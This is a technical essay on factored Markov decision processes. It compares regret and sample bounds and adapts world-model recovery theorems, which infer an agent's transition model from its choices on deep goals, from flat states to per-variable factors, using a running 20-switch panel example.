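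The bound from Chen and colleagues has the same form as the flat one, but with the total number of table rows, mJ, in place of |S||A|. For the panel, this is 800 instead of 5.2 million. The average loss per step shrinks as 1/√T, so the learner reaches a given average loss in about 6,500 times fewer steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Exploration was the hard part of these proofs. An optimistic learner adds a bonus to the estimated value of anything it has tried too rarely, and the bonus must be large enough to cover the error in its estimates. Tian and colleagues point out that with the tighter bonuses needed to remove √v, the natural choice of adding up one bonus per variable can fail to cover the error, even with two variables of two values each. They therefore add a term for every pair of variables, which matters early on but shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

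### What no learner can avoid

Tian and colleagues also prove lower bounds that hold for every learner. If every variable has at least three values and depends on itself and on some part of the action, regret in some environments must grow at least as fast as √(HJT), where J is the size of the largest table. Without such conditions, the regret from learning the dynamics can vanish. For example, if rewards depend only on the action, a learner can choose the best actions without learning how the state changes.

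Rosenberg and Mansour prove a stronger lower bound, of order

√( (m / log m) · v^d · |A| · T )

for environments they construct with slightly more than d parents per variable, and at least about log m. The construction hides m · v^d separate choice problems in one environment and lets the learner gather information about only one at a time. The exponential cost of parents is therefore unavoidable in general, as is most of the dependence on m in the bound from Chen and colleagues. Factoring gives no protection against something like the parity lamp.

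### When the parents are unknown

All these regret bounds assume that the learner is given the parents of each variable. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) showed that a learner can discover the parents while it learns to act and still be provably efficient. Rosenberg and Mansour built on this idea to obtain the first regret bound for unknown parents.

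If a set of variables contains all the true parents of switch 7, adding any other variable to the set should not change the predicted chance that switch 7 will be on. The learner therefore starts with every possible set of d parents and discards a set when adding other variables changes the prediction by more than sampling error can explain.

With high probability, the true set always survives, and a wrong set survives only if it predicts almost as well on the data so far. The learner may never find out which variables are the real parents, but it doesn't need to know them to act well.

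The guarantee's regret bound is larger than a similar bound for known parents by a factor equal to the number of possible parent sets times the square root of the size of a table. The panel has 1,140 ways to choose three parents out of 20. Because steps grow with the square of regret, the 1,140 alone allows for 1.3 million times as many steps, far more than the 6,500-fold saving from factoring. For a panel this small, the guarantee is no better than ignoring the structure. It is better on larger panels, because the number of parent sets grows roughly as the cube of the number of switches, while the number of states doubles with every switch.

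Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether the factor is necessary. In their experiments on a ring of four servers, where failures spread between neighbors, their algorithm did about as well as one that knew the parents from the start, and much better than one that ignored the factoring. But with only four servers, each has just four possible sets of three parents, so the experiments are a weak test of how much searching for the parents slows learning.

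Their learner must still be given the variables and an upper limit on the number of parents. It could not use the shuffled panel.

### When the factoring is only approximate

Few real systems factor exactly. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a battery at a wind farm, with three variables: wind power, electricity price and battery charge. Wind affects the price slightly, but a model that ignores this splits into three small parts.

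They divide the resulting error into two components. One comes from treating correlated next values as independent, as with the marble in two jars. The other comes from leaving out parents, as with the lamp.

Their learner can call a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action it chooses. When two variables have no parents in common, one call can serve both, so Lu, Shi and colleagues group variables to use as few calls as possible. At best, the number of samples depends on the largest table instead of the sum of all the tables. With enough samples, the learner's estimates of long-run value are off by at most

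ε + γ Δ / (1 − γ)²

plus a similar term for rewards, where Δ is the error of the factored approximation. More data reduces ε but not the second part, which grows quickly with the length of the task. At γ = 0.9 it is 90Δ, and at γ = 0.99 it is 9,900Δ.

The bound needs a correction for large state spaces. Lu, Shi and colleagues define Δ as the largest error in any entry of the joint transition table, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the definition. On a large panel every entry is tiny, so even a useless model can have a tiny Δ.

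Suppose the 20 switches are fair coins, the parity lamp earns a reward of 1 whenever it is lit, and the model leaves the switches out of the lamp's parents. No entry is wrong by more than 2^−20, so at γ = 0.9 the formula puts the value error below 0.0001. But a lamp that will be lit at the next step adds 0.9 to the current state's value, and the model assigns the same value whether or not the lamp will be lit. It must therefore be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases.

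The bound becomes valid if Δ is half the row error, by the standard argument that a prediction's error is at most half its row error times the range of possible values. An approximate factorization therefore has to be accurate over whole rows, not just entry by entry.

### Samples, questions and knowledge

The learning results bound the number of samples a learner needs from the world. A recovery bound concerns the questions an observer must ask an agent, and a necessity theorem concerns what an agent must know. These three requirements can be completely unrelated.

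Suppose an engineer writes the panel's 800 probabilities into a planning program. The program then has a complete model of the panel without using any samples. An observer who sees only its choices and uses the flat procedure with binary search still has to ask 27 trillion questions. Suppose a different agent trains for a billion steps on the single task of turning on switch 7 at the next step. Despite all those samples, its best policy reveals only the 18.6 bits calculated earlier.

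A learner's sample bound that counts factors shows that some algorithm can learn efficiently when someone supplies the variables. It does not imply a recovery bound that counts factors, because it doesn't show that every competent agent represents the world in factored form, or even that efficient learners must build a model. Lu, Shi and colleagues match their own sample bound, up to logarithmic terms, with a model-free algorithm that uses the same variables and parents.

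Parts of the proofs carry over. The inequality that adds errors across factors is a fact about products of probabilities, so it applies whether the estimates come from samples or from an agent's choices. Estimating each factor separately also makes sense for an observer, provided the agent can pursue goals about a single factor, such as having switch 7 on whatever the other 19 switches do.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) shows that the estimation step separates cleanly from the rest of the method. The method accepts data gathered in any way, puts an error range around each factor, and plans for the worst case within those ranges. At any point during learning, it guarantees a minimum performance with high confidence. An observer with an error bound for each factor could construct the same ranges without sampling the world. The test for unknown parents might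 also work for such an observer, because it only compares estimates whose errors have known limits.

Recovery does not use optimistic exploration. A learner needs bonuses to draw it toward situations it has rarely seen, whereas an observer specifies the situation in a goal and leaves the agent to reach it. Long mixing times do not weaken the recovery bound either, because the goals have no deadline.

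A more serious difference is that Kearns and Koller, Osband and Van Roy, and Rosenberg and Mansour all let the learner call a planner without counting its computation time, although planning in factored processes can take exponential time. Some environments avoid this problem, such as those in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021), where long-run value is a weighted sum of suitable local terms. Ignoring planning time is reasonable in a theorem about samples because it separates learning from planning. But a recovery theorem assumes that the agent already reaches its goals, which includes planning how to reach them, so it cannot ignore planning time.

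## A recovery bound that counts factors

In a factored process, an observer can recover the whole world model by asking the agent about one variable at a time. The required goal depth grows with the number of variables instead of the number of states. On the panel of 20 switches, guaranteeing a row error of 0.1 from an agent with δ = 0.1 takes a depth of about 89,000, compared with 233 million for flat states. A sharper way of combining the errors reduces the depth to about 18,000.

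No published theorem appears to give a recovery bound that counts factors instead of states. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It recovers a partial model from tasks that may end in any of a set of desired states, but that model still gives the probability of moving between flat states. The bound here directly adapts the 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues.

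### Asking about one switch

Suppose switches 2, 5 and 11 are the parents of switch 7. The observer wants to know p, the chance that switch 7 will be on at the next step if its parents are now on, off and on and the agent takes action a. The factored question covers all 131,072 configurations in which the three parents have these values, while a flat question would cover only one complete configuration.

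The goal has the same two branches as the one for the sticking door. After a marker action, the agent must make N attempts, with at most k successes on one branch and more than k on the other. Each attempt has two sub-goals. The agent must eventually take action a in any of the 131,072 configurations, then find switch 7 either on or off at the next step.

This works only if goals can be defined by sets of states. Richens and colleagues already allow that, because they let any set of state-action pairs define a sub-goal.

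The process must also be factored, so that the chance that switch 7 will be on depends only on its parents and the action. Every attempt then succeeds with probability p, whichever of the set's 131,072 configurations the agent chooses and whatever happened before, so the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. No policy can beat the binomial chance on either branch, and a policy that keeps returning to the set attains it.

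The last premise is that the agent is competent, meaning that its failure rate on these goals is at most δ. Any agent that meets the premise of the original theorem also meets this one, because factored goals are among the goals of depth n. The converse is false, so the factored result assumes less about the agent, though it assumes more about the world.

The rest of the proof carries over unchanged, so the observer obtains an estimate p̂ with

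|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The formula is the same as before, but p is now the probability of one switch's next value instead of the probability of a complete next configuration. This makes a large difference at shallow depths. If every switch behaves like a fair coin and the agent is perfect, the flat procedure at depth 41 returns a row of zeros, with a row error of 1. At the same depth, the factored procedure queries the agent about each switch over 20 attempts, the agent changes its bet at 10, and every estimate is exactly one half.

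The factored test also makes a weaker assumption about the environment. The original proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, whereas the factored test requires only that the agent can always get back to some configuration with the right parent values. Suppose the panel has a fuse that can blow and that nobody can replace. No agent can return to a configuration with an intact fuse after it blows, so the flat test fails for half the configurations. If the fuse is not a parent of any switch, the factored tests for the switches still work. The fuse's chance of blowing is the only part that cannot be recovered, because the agent cannot try it repeatedly.

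### How many questions

The observer needs one test for each threshold k, action, variable, setting of that variable's parents, and next value. The number of tests is therefore of order

n · |A| · m · v^(d+1)

where Nayebi gives n|A||S|² for flat states. With 20 attempts per goal, the panel needs 20 × 5 × 20 × 2⁴ = 32,000 tests instead of 110 trillion. An observer who knows the chance that a switch will be on also knows the chance that it will be off, which halves the number to 16,000. Binary search over k reduces it to 4,000.

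The number of parents affects the number of tests but not the depth. Each extra parent per switch doubles the number of tests. For the parity lamp, which has 20 parents, each test must name a complete configuration.

### Combining the errors

For one variable with v possible values, the errors add up exactly as they did for a flat row with v possible next states. The row error of a single factor is at most √(2(v − 1)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Osband and Van Roy showed that the row error of a joint prediction is at most the sum of its factors' row errors, so

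row error ≤ m √( 2(v − 1) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Solving for the depth that guarantees a row error of ε gives

n − 1 ≥ 2m²(v − 1) / ((1 − δ)ε²)

The corresponding requirement for flat states replaces m²(v − 1) with v^m − 1. For the panel, the factored formula gives about 89,000 and the flat formula gives about 233 million.

Both formulas apply to the raw estimates, which may not sum to 1. The inequality from Osband and Van Roy requires probabilities that do, so with three or more values per variable the observer must first divide each factor's estimates by their sum. This at most doubles the factor's error, and so at most quadruples the required depth. With two values, the observer estimates one probability and subtracts it from 1 to get the other, so the estimates already sum to 1.

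For very small systems, factoring does not improve the guarantee. With binary variables, m² is larger than 2^m − 1 for two, three or four variables, and the factored formula gives the smaller depth only for five or more.

Variables whose next values are certain add no error, so m can count only the variables that are random for a given state and action. If each action on the panel can change only three switches at random, the factored formula gives a depth of about 2,000, slightly worse than the flat guarantee of 1,560, but the factored procedure still has only 800 probabilities to recover instead of 5.2 million rows. Bias also reduces the depth. It falls to about 32,000 if every switch lands on its more likely value 90% of the time, compared with 2.7 million for flat states.

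Many predictions don't need the whole row. Predicting whether switch 7 will be on at the next step uses a single table entry, and guaranteeing that entry to within 0.05 takes a depth of only about 220.

### Replacing m² with m

Adding row errors allows for the worst case, in which the errors of all 20 switches fully reinforce one another. Errors in independent variables partly cancel, so the true row error grows more like √m than m. Two other distance measures reflect this slower growth.

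The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model P̂ from the truth P is the average, under P, of log(P/P̂). When P and P̂ are both products of independent factors, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergence of the joint prediction equals the sum of the factors' divergences. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the row error by √(2 × divergence).

When a factor's errors are small relative to its probabilities, its divergence is roughly proportional to the square of those errors, and the single-entry bound limits it to about (v − 1)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)). Adding up m of these and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

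row error ≤ about √( 2m(v − 1) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The required depth now grows with m instead of m². For the panel it is about 4,400.

This argument works only if every next value that can occur has a probability well above 1/N. The recovery procedure records rarer values as impossible, and the divergence is infinite whenever a model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. If a switch comes on once in 10,000 steps, for example, an observer at a depth of 4,400 would put that chance at zero. This mistake adds only 0.0002 to the row error, but it makes the divergence infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound.

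The Hellinger distance avoids the problem because it is always finite. Its square is half the sum of (√P − √P̂)² over all outcomes. The squared distance between two product distributions is at most the sum of the squared distances between their corresponding factors. The row error is at most 2√2 times the Hellinger distance.

Since (√p − √p̂)² is at most (p − p̂)²/p, the single-entry bound limits each factor's squared distance to (v − 1)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)), even for rare values. The result is

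row error ≤ √( 8m(v − 1) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This requires four times the depth of the KL estimate but has no condition on rare values. The table compares the depths that guarantee a row error of 0.1 for binary variables when δ = 0.1.

| Variables, m | Flat states | Adding row errors | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,300 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 6,900 | 5,600 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 227,000 | 22,000 | 8,900 |
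| 20 | 233 million | 89,000 | 18,000 |
| 40 | 244 trillion | 356,000 | 36,000 |

Going from 20 to 40 switches doubles the depth in the last column but multiplies the depth in the flat column by about a million.

### Other agents and other proofs

Chebyshev's inequality is loose here as well. A perfect agent's choices determine each switch's probability to within 0.69/N, so adding the errors of 20 switches gives a row error of at most 27.7/N. Reducing that bound to 0.1 takes 278 attempts, or a depth of 557. The flat procedure would need a depth of up to 14.5 million for the same agent.

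The later recovery proofs adapt in the same way, because each depends on the environment only through a binomial count. For agents that randomize, Cifuentes's bound raises the panel's depth from 89,000 to about 132,000 when the observer adds the row errors.

Lu and colleagues build their certificates from goals whose best chance of success depends on one transition probability and nothing else. The factored goals have the same property with respect to one table entry, so an auditor could certify the panel's 800 probabilities instead of its 5.5 trillion transition entries. With binary variables, their faster error bound adds up to a row error of at most

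m / ((N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + mδ / (2(1 − 2δ))

At δ = 0.005, about 400 attempts are enough for a row error of 0.1, compared with 5.6 million for flat states.

But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, and it now grows with the number of variables. On the panel, it stays below 0.1 only for δ up to just under 1%, compared with about 8% for the flat version. For a less reliable agent, the slower bound from Richens and colleagues is more useful, because enough depth makes up for any failure rate below 1.

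Factoring helps most with Nayebi's average-case bound, where the flat version guaranteed almost nothing. With flat states, the average row error is |S| times the average entry error, so keeping it below 0.1 on the panel requires an average failure rate of at most about six in 100 million. With factors, the multiplier falls from a million to mv = 40, and an average failure rate below about 1 in 600 is enough, given sufficient depth. But with the cut-off at a margin of one quarter, that depth means at least 480,000 attempts per goal, and the average then covers more than 750 million goals.

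### Errors over a simulated trajectory

People usually want a world model to predict many steps ahead. If the observer simulates a fixed policy for T steps, the errors in the trajectory probabilities sum to at most T times the one-step row error, by the same argument that adds errors across factors. At a row error of 0.1 per step, this bound reaches 2 after 20 steps and then guarantees nothing, because the error between any two distributions is at most 2.

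Keeping the total at 0.1 over 100 steps would then require a row error of 0.001 per step. Since depth grows with the inverse square of the error, adding row errors gives a depth of almost 900 million. Using the Hellinger distance instead gives about 1.8 million for the same 100 steps on the panel. A trajectory's probability is a product of T × m terms, so the squared distances add up across steps as they do across variables, and the depth grows only in proportion to T.

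For total reward, Osband and Van Roy give a more informative calculation, which splits the average gap between a policy's reward in the model and its real reward into one-step errors. Apart from errors in the rewards themselves, each error is at most half the row error times the span, which is the largest difference in future reward between any two states in the model. Only the states that the policy visits contribute. If an agent can recover quickly from any bad state, the span stays small and the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the span grows with the length of the task, and the gap can grow with the square of that length.

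### When the chance of success varies within the set

The binomial argument fails if attempts in different parts of the set have different chances of success. Suppose the observer has overlooked a fourth parent, switch 14. When the three listed parents are on, off and on, switch 7 comes on 40% of the time if switch 14 is on and 20% of the time if it is off. The agent can now choose where to make its attempts. On the "at most k" branch it should try only while switch 14 is off, and on the "more than k" branch only while it is on.

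In general, suppose the chance of success ranges from p_low to p_high across the set. We can model each attempt as a uniform random draw between 0 and 1 that succeeds if it falls below the current chance of success. Whatever the agent does, its number of successes is then at least the number of draws below p_low and at most the number below p_high. This is an example of stochastic dominance, in which one random quantity is at least as likely as another to exceed any given level.

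Write F_low(k) and F_high(k) for the chance of at most k successes when every attempt succeeds with probability p_low or p_high. The best chance on the "at most k" branch is F_low(k), and the best chance on the other branch is 1 − F_high(k). An agent that picks "at most k" must therefore satisfy

F_low(k) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F_high(k))

Since F_high(k) is never larger than F_low(k), the inequality remains true with F_low in both places. It is then the same inequality as in the original proof, for a process whose chance of success is p_low, and it implies that the switching point cannot lie far below N·p_low. The choice of "more than k" just before the switch implies in the same way that the switching point cannot lie far above N·p_high. Together they give

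p_low − e_low ≤ p̂ ≤ p_high + e_high

where e_low and e_high are the single-entry error bounds at p_low and p_high. The estimate lands in the true range, up to the usual error.

The agent mostly determines where in the range the estimate falls. With 100 attempts at switch 7, an agent can achieve "at most 30" with over 99% probability and "more than 30" with over 97% probability. An agent with δ = 0.1 may pick either, and it can switch anywhere from k = 25 to k = 34, giving estimates from 0.25 to 0.34. Deeper goals widen this range. As N grows, an agent can achieve either branch almost certainly for every threshold between 20% and 40% of N, so an agent with any failure rate above zero can eventually switch almost anywhere between those limits. A perfect agent would switch at about 29% of N.

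These ranges matter when the factorization is only approximate. A binary variable whose chance of success varies by w within each set can add 2w to the row error, and these errors sum across variables. If every switch on the panel has a range of 0.01, the total can reach 0.4. To keep the total below 0.05, the ranges must be no wider than about 0.001.

Nayebi adds a single term to the average entry error to account for a related mismatch between the recorded transition probabilities and the effects of deliberately choosing an action. A factored model needs one such term per variable, because its prediction is the product of all the factors.

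### When the next values depend on one another

The joint prediction can be wrong even if every single-variable estimate is exact. An observer who asks separately about the two jars that share one marble recovers each jar's probability correctly, but the resulting model has a row error of 1. Neither deeper goals nor a better agent can reduce this error, because the questions never concern both jars at once.

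The total row error therefore also includes the distance between the true joint distribution and the product of its single-variable probabilities. The observer can look for this distance by using goals that name the next values of two variables, such as "at the next step, find both jars full", and comparing the estimated joint probability with the product of the separate estimates.

The panel has 190 pairs of switches, and each pair has up to six parents between them. Checking all pairs under five actions takes 190 × 2⁶ × 5 = 60,800 further probabilities. If two switches turn out to be dependent, the observer can merge them into one variable with four values and up to six parents.

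Checking pairs of variables can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose two switches behave like independent fair coins and a third comes on exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the switches are independent, but together they determine the third. Detecting this pattern requires goals about three variables, and larger patterns require goals about more. An observer who cannot rule out dependence among all 20 next values in advance must again ask about complete configurations.

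### When the parents are unknown

Suppose the observer knows the variables and that each has at most three parents, but doesn't know which ones. Each switch then has 1,140 possible sets of three parents. To test a candidate set, the observer fixes the switches in it and one extra switch, then compares the estimates for the extra switch's two values. If the candidate set is correct, the estimates agree to within the recovery error, so a larger difference means the set is missing a parent.

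Testing every group of four switches this way takes 387,600 probabilities per switch, or about 7.8 million for the panel. That is far more than the 800 needed when the parents are known, but only about 1.4 millionths of the number of transition entries.

However, because the agent chooses where to make its attempts, a candidate set can pass even if it lacks two parents. Suppose switch 7 comes on 90% of the time when switches 14 and 15 differ and 10% of the time when they match, and the candidate set contains neither 14 nor 15. If the observer holds switch 14 fixed, the agent can still choose attempts where switch 15 matches it or differs from it, so the chance of success ranges from 10% to 90% whichever value switch 14 has. A perfect agent gives an estimate near one half for both values of switch 14, so the candidate set passes.

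Holding six switches fixed closes this gap, because some group of six always contains both the candidate set and the true parents. With 38,760 groups, 64 settings per group and five actions, this requires about 250 million probabilities for the panel.

Another method needs far fewer questions but is harder for the agent. The observer picks a complete configuration at random, flips one switch in it, and compares switch 7's chance of coming on in the two configurations. The agent can't choose the configuration, because each test specifies a single one. If the flipped switch is a true parent, flipping it changes switch 7's chance for at least one of the four settings of the other two parents, so a random configuration reveals it at least a quarter of the time. After 40 random configurations, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 100,000. Doing this for every pair of switches and every action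 takes 160,000 probabilities. But the agent must keep returning to one exact configuration out of a million, which is possible under the theorem only because its goals have no deadline.

No method of this kind finds weak dependencies. At a depth of 89,000 and δ = 0.1, each estimate can be off by 0.0025, so a parent that changes a switch's chances by less than 0.005 can go unnoticed. One such parent adds little to the row error, but if every switch on the panel has one, together they can add 0.2, twice the maximum error that this depth was supposed to guarantee.

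### When the variables are unknown

All these tests assume that the observer can write down the set of configurations in which switch 7 is on. An observer who has only a list of 1,048,576 numbered configurations cannot do this. The observer could treat the binary digits of the numbers as variables, but if the numbering is shuffled, the digits don't correspond to the switches.

The agent can still answer the questions, but the answers no longer describe a small table. Suppose every switch lands on its more likely value 90% of the time. Under a random numbering, each digit is 1 in a random half of the configurations, so its chance of being 1 at the next step is typically within about 0.07 of one half, whatever the present state. The observer would conclude that the digits are roughly fair coins and predict that all configurations are about equally likely, but about 99% of the probability falls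 on 2% of them. The row error is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2, although every single-digit estimate looks reasonable.

The observer can discover that the digits are the wrong variables by holding more digits fixed or asking about several at once, but this doesn't reveal the right ones. Specifying a numbering of the panel's configurations takes about 19.5 million bits, and an agent's answer to one two-branch goal supplies at most one bit. In the worst case, the observer must therefore ask millions of questions to find the variables before asking the 4,000 questions about the switches.

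## Necessity theorems that already count something other than states

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a necessity theorem about variables in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a year before the flat recovery bound appeared. Later theorems count blocks of tasks, predictive tests or single transitions. Some of these alternatives to counting states work better with factoring than others.

### Variables in a causal network

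Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network. The network has the same product form as a factored process, but a variable's parents are its direct causes, and one variable can influence another within the same instant. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the decision and some of the variables.

Competence in this setting means deciding well after the environment is altered, when the agent is told what changed but gets no practice. A local change replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone, for example by forcing a switch on or flipping it. A mixture applies one of several changes at random, with known probabilities. The agent's regret, r, is its largest loss of expected utility under any of these changes, compared with the best decision rule for the altered environment.

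Their Theorem 1 covers a perfect agent, one with r = 0 for every mixture of local changes. The agent's decisions determine the entire network upstream of the utility, including which variables cause which and every probability in their tables. Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. For small r, an observer can recover every table entry with an error that grows in proportion to r. The observer may miss causal links whose effects are about as small as r, but never adds a false one. Theorem 3 proves the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to decide with small regret.

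The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, meaning the exceptions have no volume in the space of possible tables. An exception requires a coincidence, such as a cause that affects the variance of a payoff but not its average. The theorems also assume that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and that the decision doesn't affect any variable that determines the utility.

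The proof recovers each probability from the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a switch influences a lamp, and the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the lamp is on. The lamp is on with probability 0.7 if the switch is on and 0.2 if it is off, and the observer wants to recover the 0.7. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will force the switch on and leave the lamp alone, and otherwise someone will force the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability 0.7q, so a perfect agent guesses "on" only when q exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. The observer sees the guess change at 0.714 and divides 0.5 by that number to get 0.7. An agent with a regret of 0.05 could change its guess anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, which would give estimates between 0.74 and 0.67.

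The observer can then use the lamp's table to work out what influences the switch. Suppose a lever influences it. The observer forces the lever on and finds, by the same method, that the lamp is on with probability 0.6. This must equal 0.2 plus 0.5 times the probability that the switch is on, so the switch is on with probability 0.8. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the argument as an induction from the utility to its causes, then to the causes of those causes.

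### How the error grows with the number of variables

Theorem 2 gives the dependence on regret but not on the number of variables. The proof shows that if the error at one variable is proportional to r, so is the error at the next one upstream, but it doesn't track the constant. In the example, the observer computes the switch's probability from the lamp's by dividing by 0.5, the difference the switch makes to the lamp. This doubles any error, and every further link of the same strength doubles it again.

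A better proof could not remove this growth. Consider a chain of ten on/off variables that ends in the lamp, where every link has a strength of 0.5 and the agent sees none of the variables before it guesses. Changing a table entry of the first variable by x changes the lamp's probability by at most x/512, and no local change to the chain can strengthen this effect. An agent that is wrong about the entry by x therefore has a regret of at most x/256, so a regret of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.25. In a chain of 20 variables, an agent could have a regret of 1/262,144 and know nothing about the first variable.

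The error grows much more slowly in wide, shallow networks. Suppose the agent can take either a fixed payoff of 0.5 or a payoff equal to the fraction of 20 switches that are on. Each switch contributes one twentieth of the second payoff, so a regret of 0.001 allows an error of 0.02 for any one switch. With m switches and a regret of r, the error for any one switch can be m × r.

The factored recovery bound avoids the exponential case because its goals can refer to any variable directly, such as having switch 7 on at the next step. Richens and Everitt use one fixed utility, so an observer learns about a distant variable only through the variables between it and the utility. Their setting also has no goal depth to compensate for poor performance, so only lower regret reduces the error.

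Richens and Everitt tested the procedure in 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden on/off variables. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because every environment had only two hidden variables, the experiment doesn't show how the error grows as variables are added.

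The theorem also requires competence across a very large set of changes. An on/off switch has four local changes (leave it, flip it, force it on, force it off), so 20 switches have about 1.1 trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. The proof uses far fewer, but finding a switch's parents still means trying different settings of the other variables. For 20 switches that all affect the utility directly, this takes about 10 million settings. If each switch has three parents and the observer already knows which they are, 160 settings are enough. Either way, the observer must know what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

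The theorem assumes that the decision cannot affect the relevant variables, so it covers prediction tasks but not Markov decision processes, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.

### Causal links within one instant

Competence at goals cannot always reveal what causes what. Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are either both on or both off at each step, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. X might be random, with a wire that makes Y copy it, or the wire might run the other way. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so every goal has the same best policy and the same best chance of success. An agent can therefore be perfect at goals of every depth without knowing which way the wire runs, and no observer can work out the direction from the agent's choices. Nayebi notes that this limit applies generally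 to components of the state that change at the same time.

The direction matters once someone interferes with the lamps. If someone holds X on, Y comes on under the first wiring but still comes on only half the time under the second. The local changes that Richens and Everitt consider include this kind of interference, so an agent that adapts to all these changes must know the direction. Goals would also reveal the direction if the agent could force X on, because the wiring would then affect the transition probabilities.

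A factored process has no such links. Elsewhere, an observer who merges the two lamps into one variable can still predict the effects of every available action. The merged model fails only when someone intervenes in a way that none of those actions do.

Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp comes on, so that it comes on half the time under either of two actions. The choice of action may make no difference, or the second action may reverse the effect of the toss. If the lamp came on after the first action, it would also have come on after the second if the choice makes no difference, but would have stayed off if the second action reverses the effect.

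### Blocks of tasks

Nayebi's remaining theorems concern agents that see only part of their world and must remember the rest. In these theorems, a test is a fixed sequence of actions and an event, such as waiting twice and then finding the lamp on. The agent bets for or against the event, and its failure rate compares its chance of winning with that of the better bet.

As in Nayebi's recovery bound, a low average failure rate δ̄ allows few wrong bets on clear-cut events, whose probability is at least γ away from one half. Each of these wrong bets has a failure rate of at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), so by Theorem 2 they make up at most δ̄/c(γ) of all tests. With γ = 1/4, c(γ) is 2/3 and the limit is 1.5 δ̄.

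The same reasoning limits what the agent can forget. Suppose two histories leave the agent's memory in the same state but call for opposite clear-cut bets on some test. The agent bets the same way after both, so it is wrong after one, and its average failure rate over the two is at least c(γ)/2.

Corollary 3 applies this to tests that fall into separate blocks, where block i makes up a share p_i of all tests. Draw a test from block i and a pair of histories that end in the same observation. The probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories, even though the test calls for opposite clear-cut bets, is at most

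2δ̄ / ( p_i · c(γ) )

With γ = 1/4, this is 3δ̄/p_i. The table shows the limit for δ̄ = 0.001.

| Number of equal blocks | Limit on missed distinctions in any one block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | none (the formula gives 3) |

The failure rate needed for a useful bound is inversely proportional to the number of blocks. If each of the panel's 20 switches has its own block, an average failure rate of 1 in 600 keeps the bound at 0.1. With one block per flat state, the same bound would require a rate of about 3 in 100 million.

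The limit for a single block covers the worst case, in which all of the agent's failures fall in that block. The overall failure rate is the weighted average of the blocks' rates, so missed distinctions average at most 0.003 across all blocks, however many there are. With 1,000 blocks, the agent could lose at most three completely, and fewer than 30 could have more than 0.1 missed distinctions, though we cannot tell from the average which blocks these are.

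Nayebi calls this result informational modularity. It shows that the agent keeps the information each block needs, but not that it stores each block's information separately. Suppose an agent must remember the positions of two switches that it can no longer see. It could keep one bit for each, or number the four combinations in a random order and remember the number. Both memories distinguish the same histories, so the corollary applies equally to both, even though no part of the second memory corresponds to either switch. An agent that remembers one flat state out of a million also satisfies the corollary. Success on many blocks of tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent represents the world in factored form.

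### Predictive tests

An even bet shows only whether an event's chance is above or below one half. To recover the chance itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose switch 7 has a 30% chance of coming on, and the observer offers ten lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent prefers the switch to the first three lotteries and each of the others to the switch, so the estimate is 3/10. With L evenly spaced lotteries, Theorem 3 limits the mean squared error of the estimates to

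2δ̄ + 1/(4L²)

No question requires repeated attempts, so the observer doesn't need deep goals, but the agent must be far more reliable. An average row error of 0.1 on the panel requires an average error of at most 0.0025 across its 800 probabilities. With 400 lotteries per probability, the theorem guarantees this if the average failure rate is about 2 in a million, compared with 1 in 600 when goals are deep enough.

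The requirement is stricter because small errors barely reduce the agent's performance here. If an agent's estimate is off by x, it chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance falls between its estimate and the true value. Each wrong choice reduces its chance of winning by less than x, so the average loss over all lotteries is only about x²/2. Deep goals magnify the same error because they depend on the total over many attempts.

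Theorem 4 goes further and recovers rules for updating predictions. It assumes that the probabilities of u core tests determine the probability of every other test as a weighted sum. These u probabilities can then serve as the state, and every combination of action and observation has a u × u table that updates them. The observer estimates the core tests' probabilities after u different histories, both directly and after each possible next action and observation. If |O| is the number of possible observations, the total squared error of these estimates is at most

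u² (1 + |A||O|) ( 2δ̄ + 1/(4L²) )

The factor in front is the number of probabilities the observer estimates. Once the total error is small enough, the squared error of the update tables is proportional to the expression above. The constant of proportionality is larger when the chosen histories give nearly redundant predictions.

The number of core tests, u, can be far smaller than the number of states. If 20 switches behave like fair coins tossed again at every step, there are about a million configurations, but u = 1 because the past is irrelevant to the future. But u is not the number of factors either, because combining independent processes multiplies their values of u.

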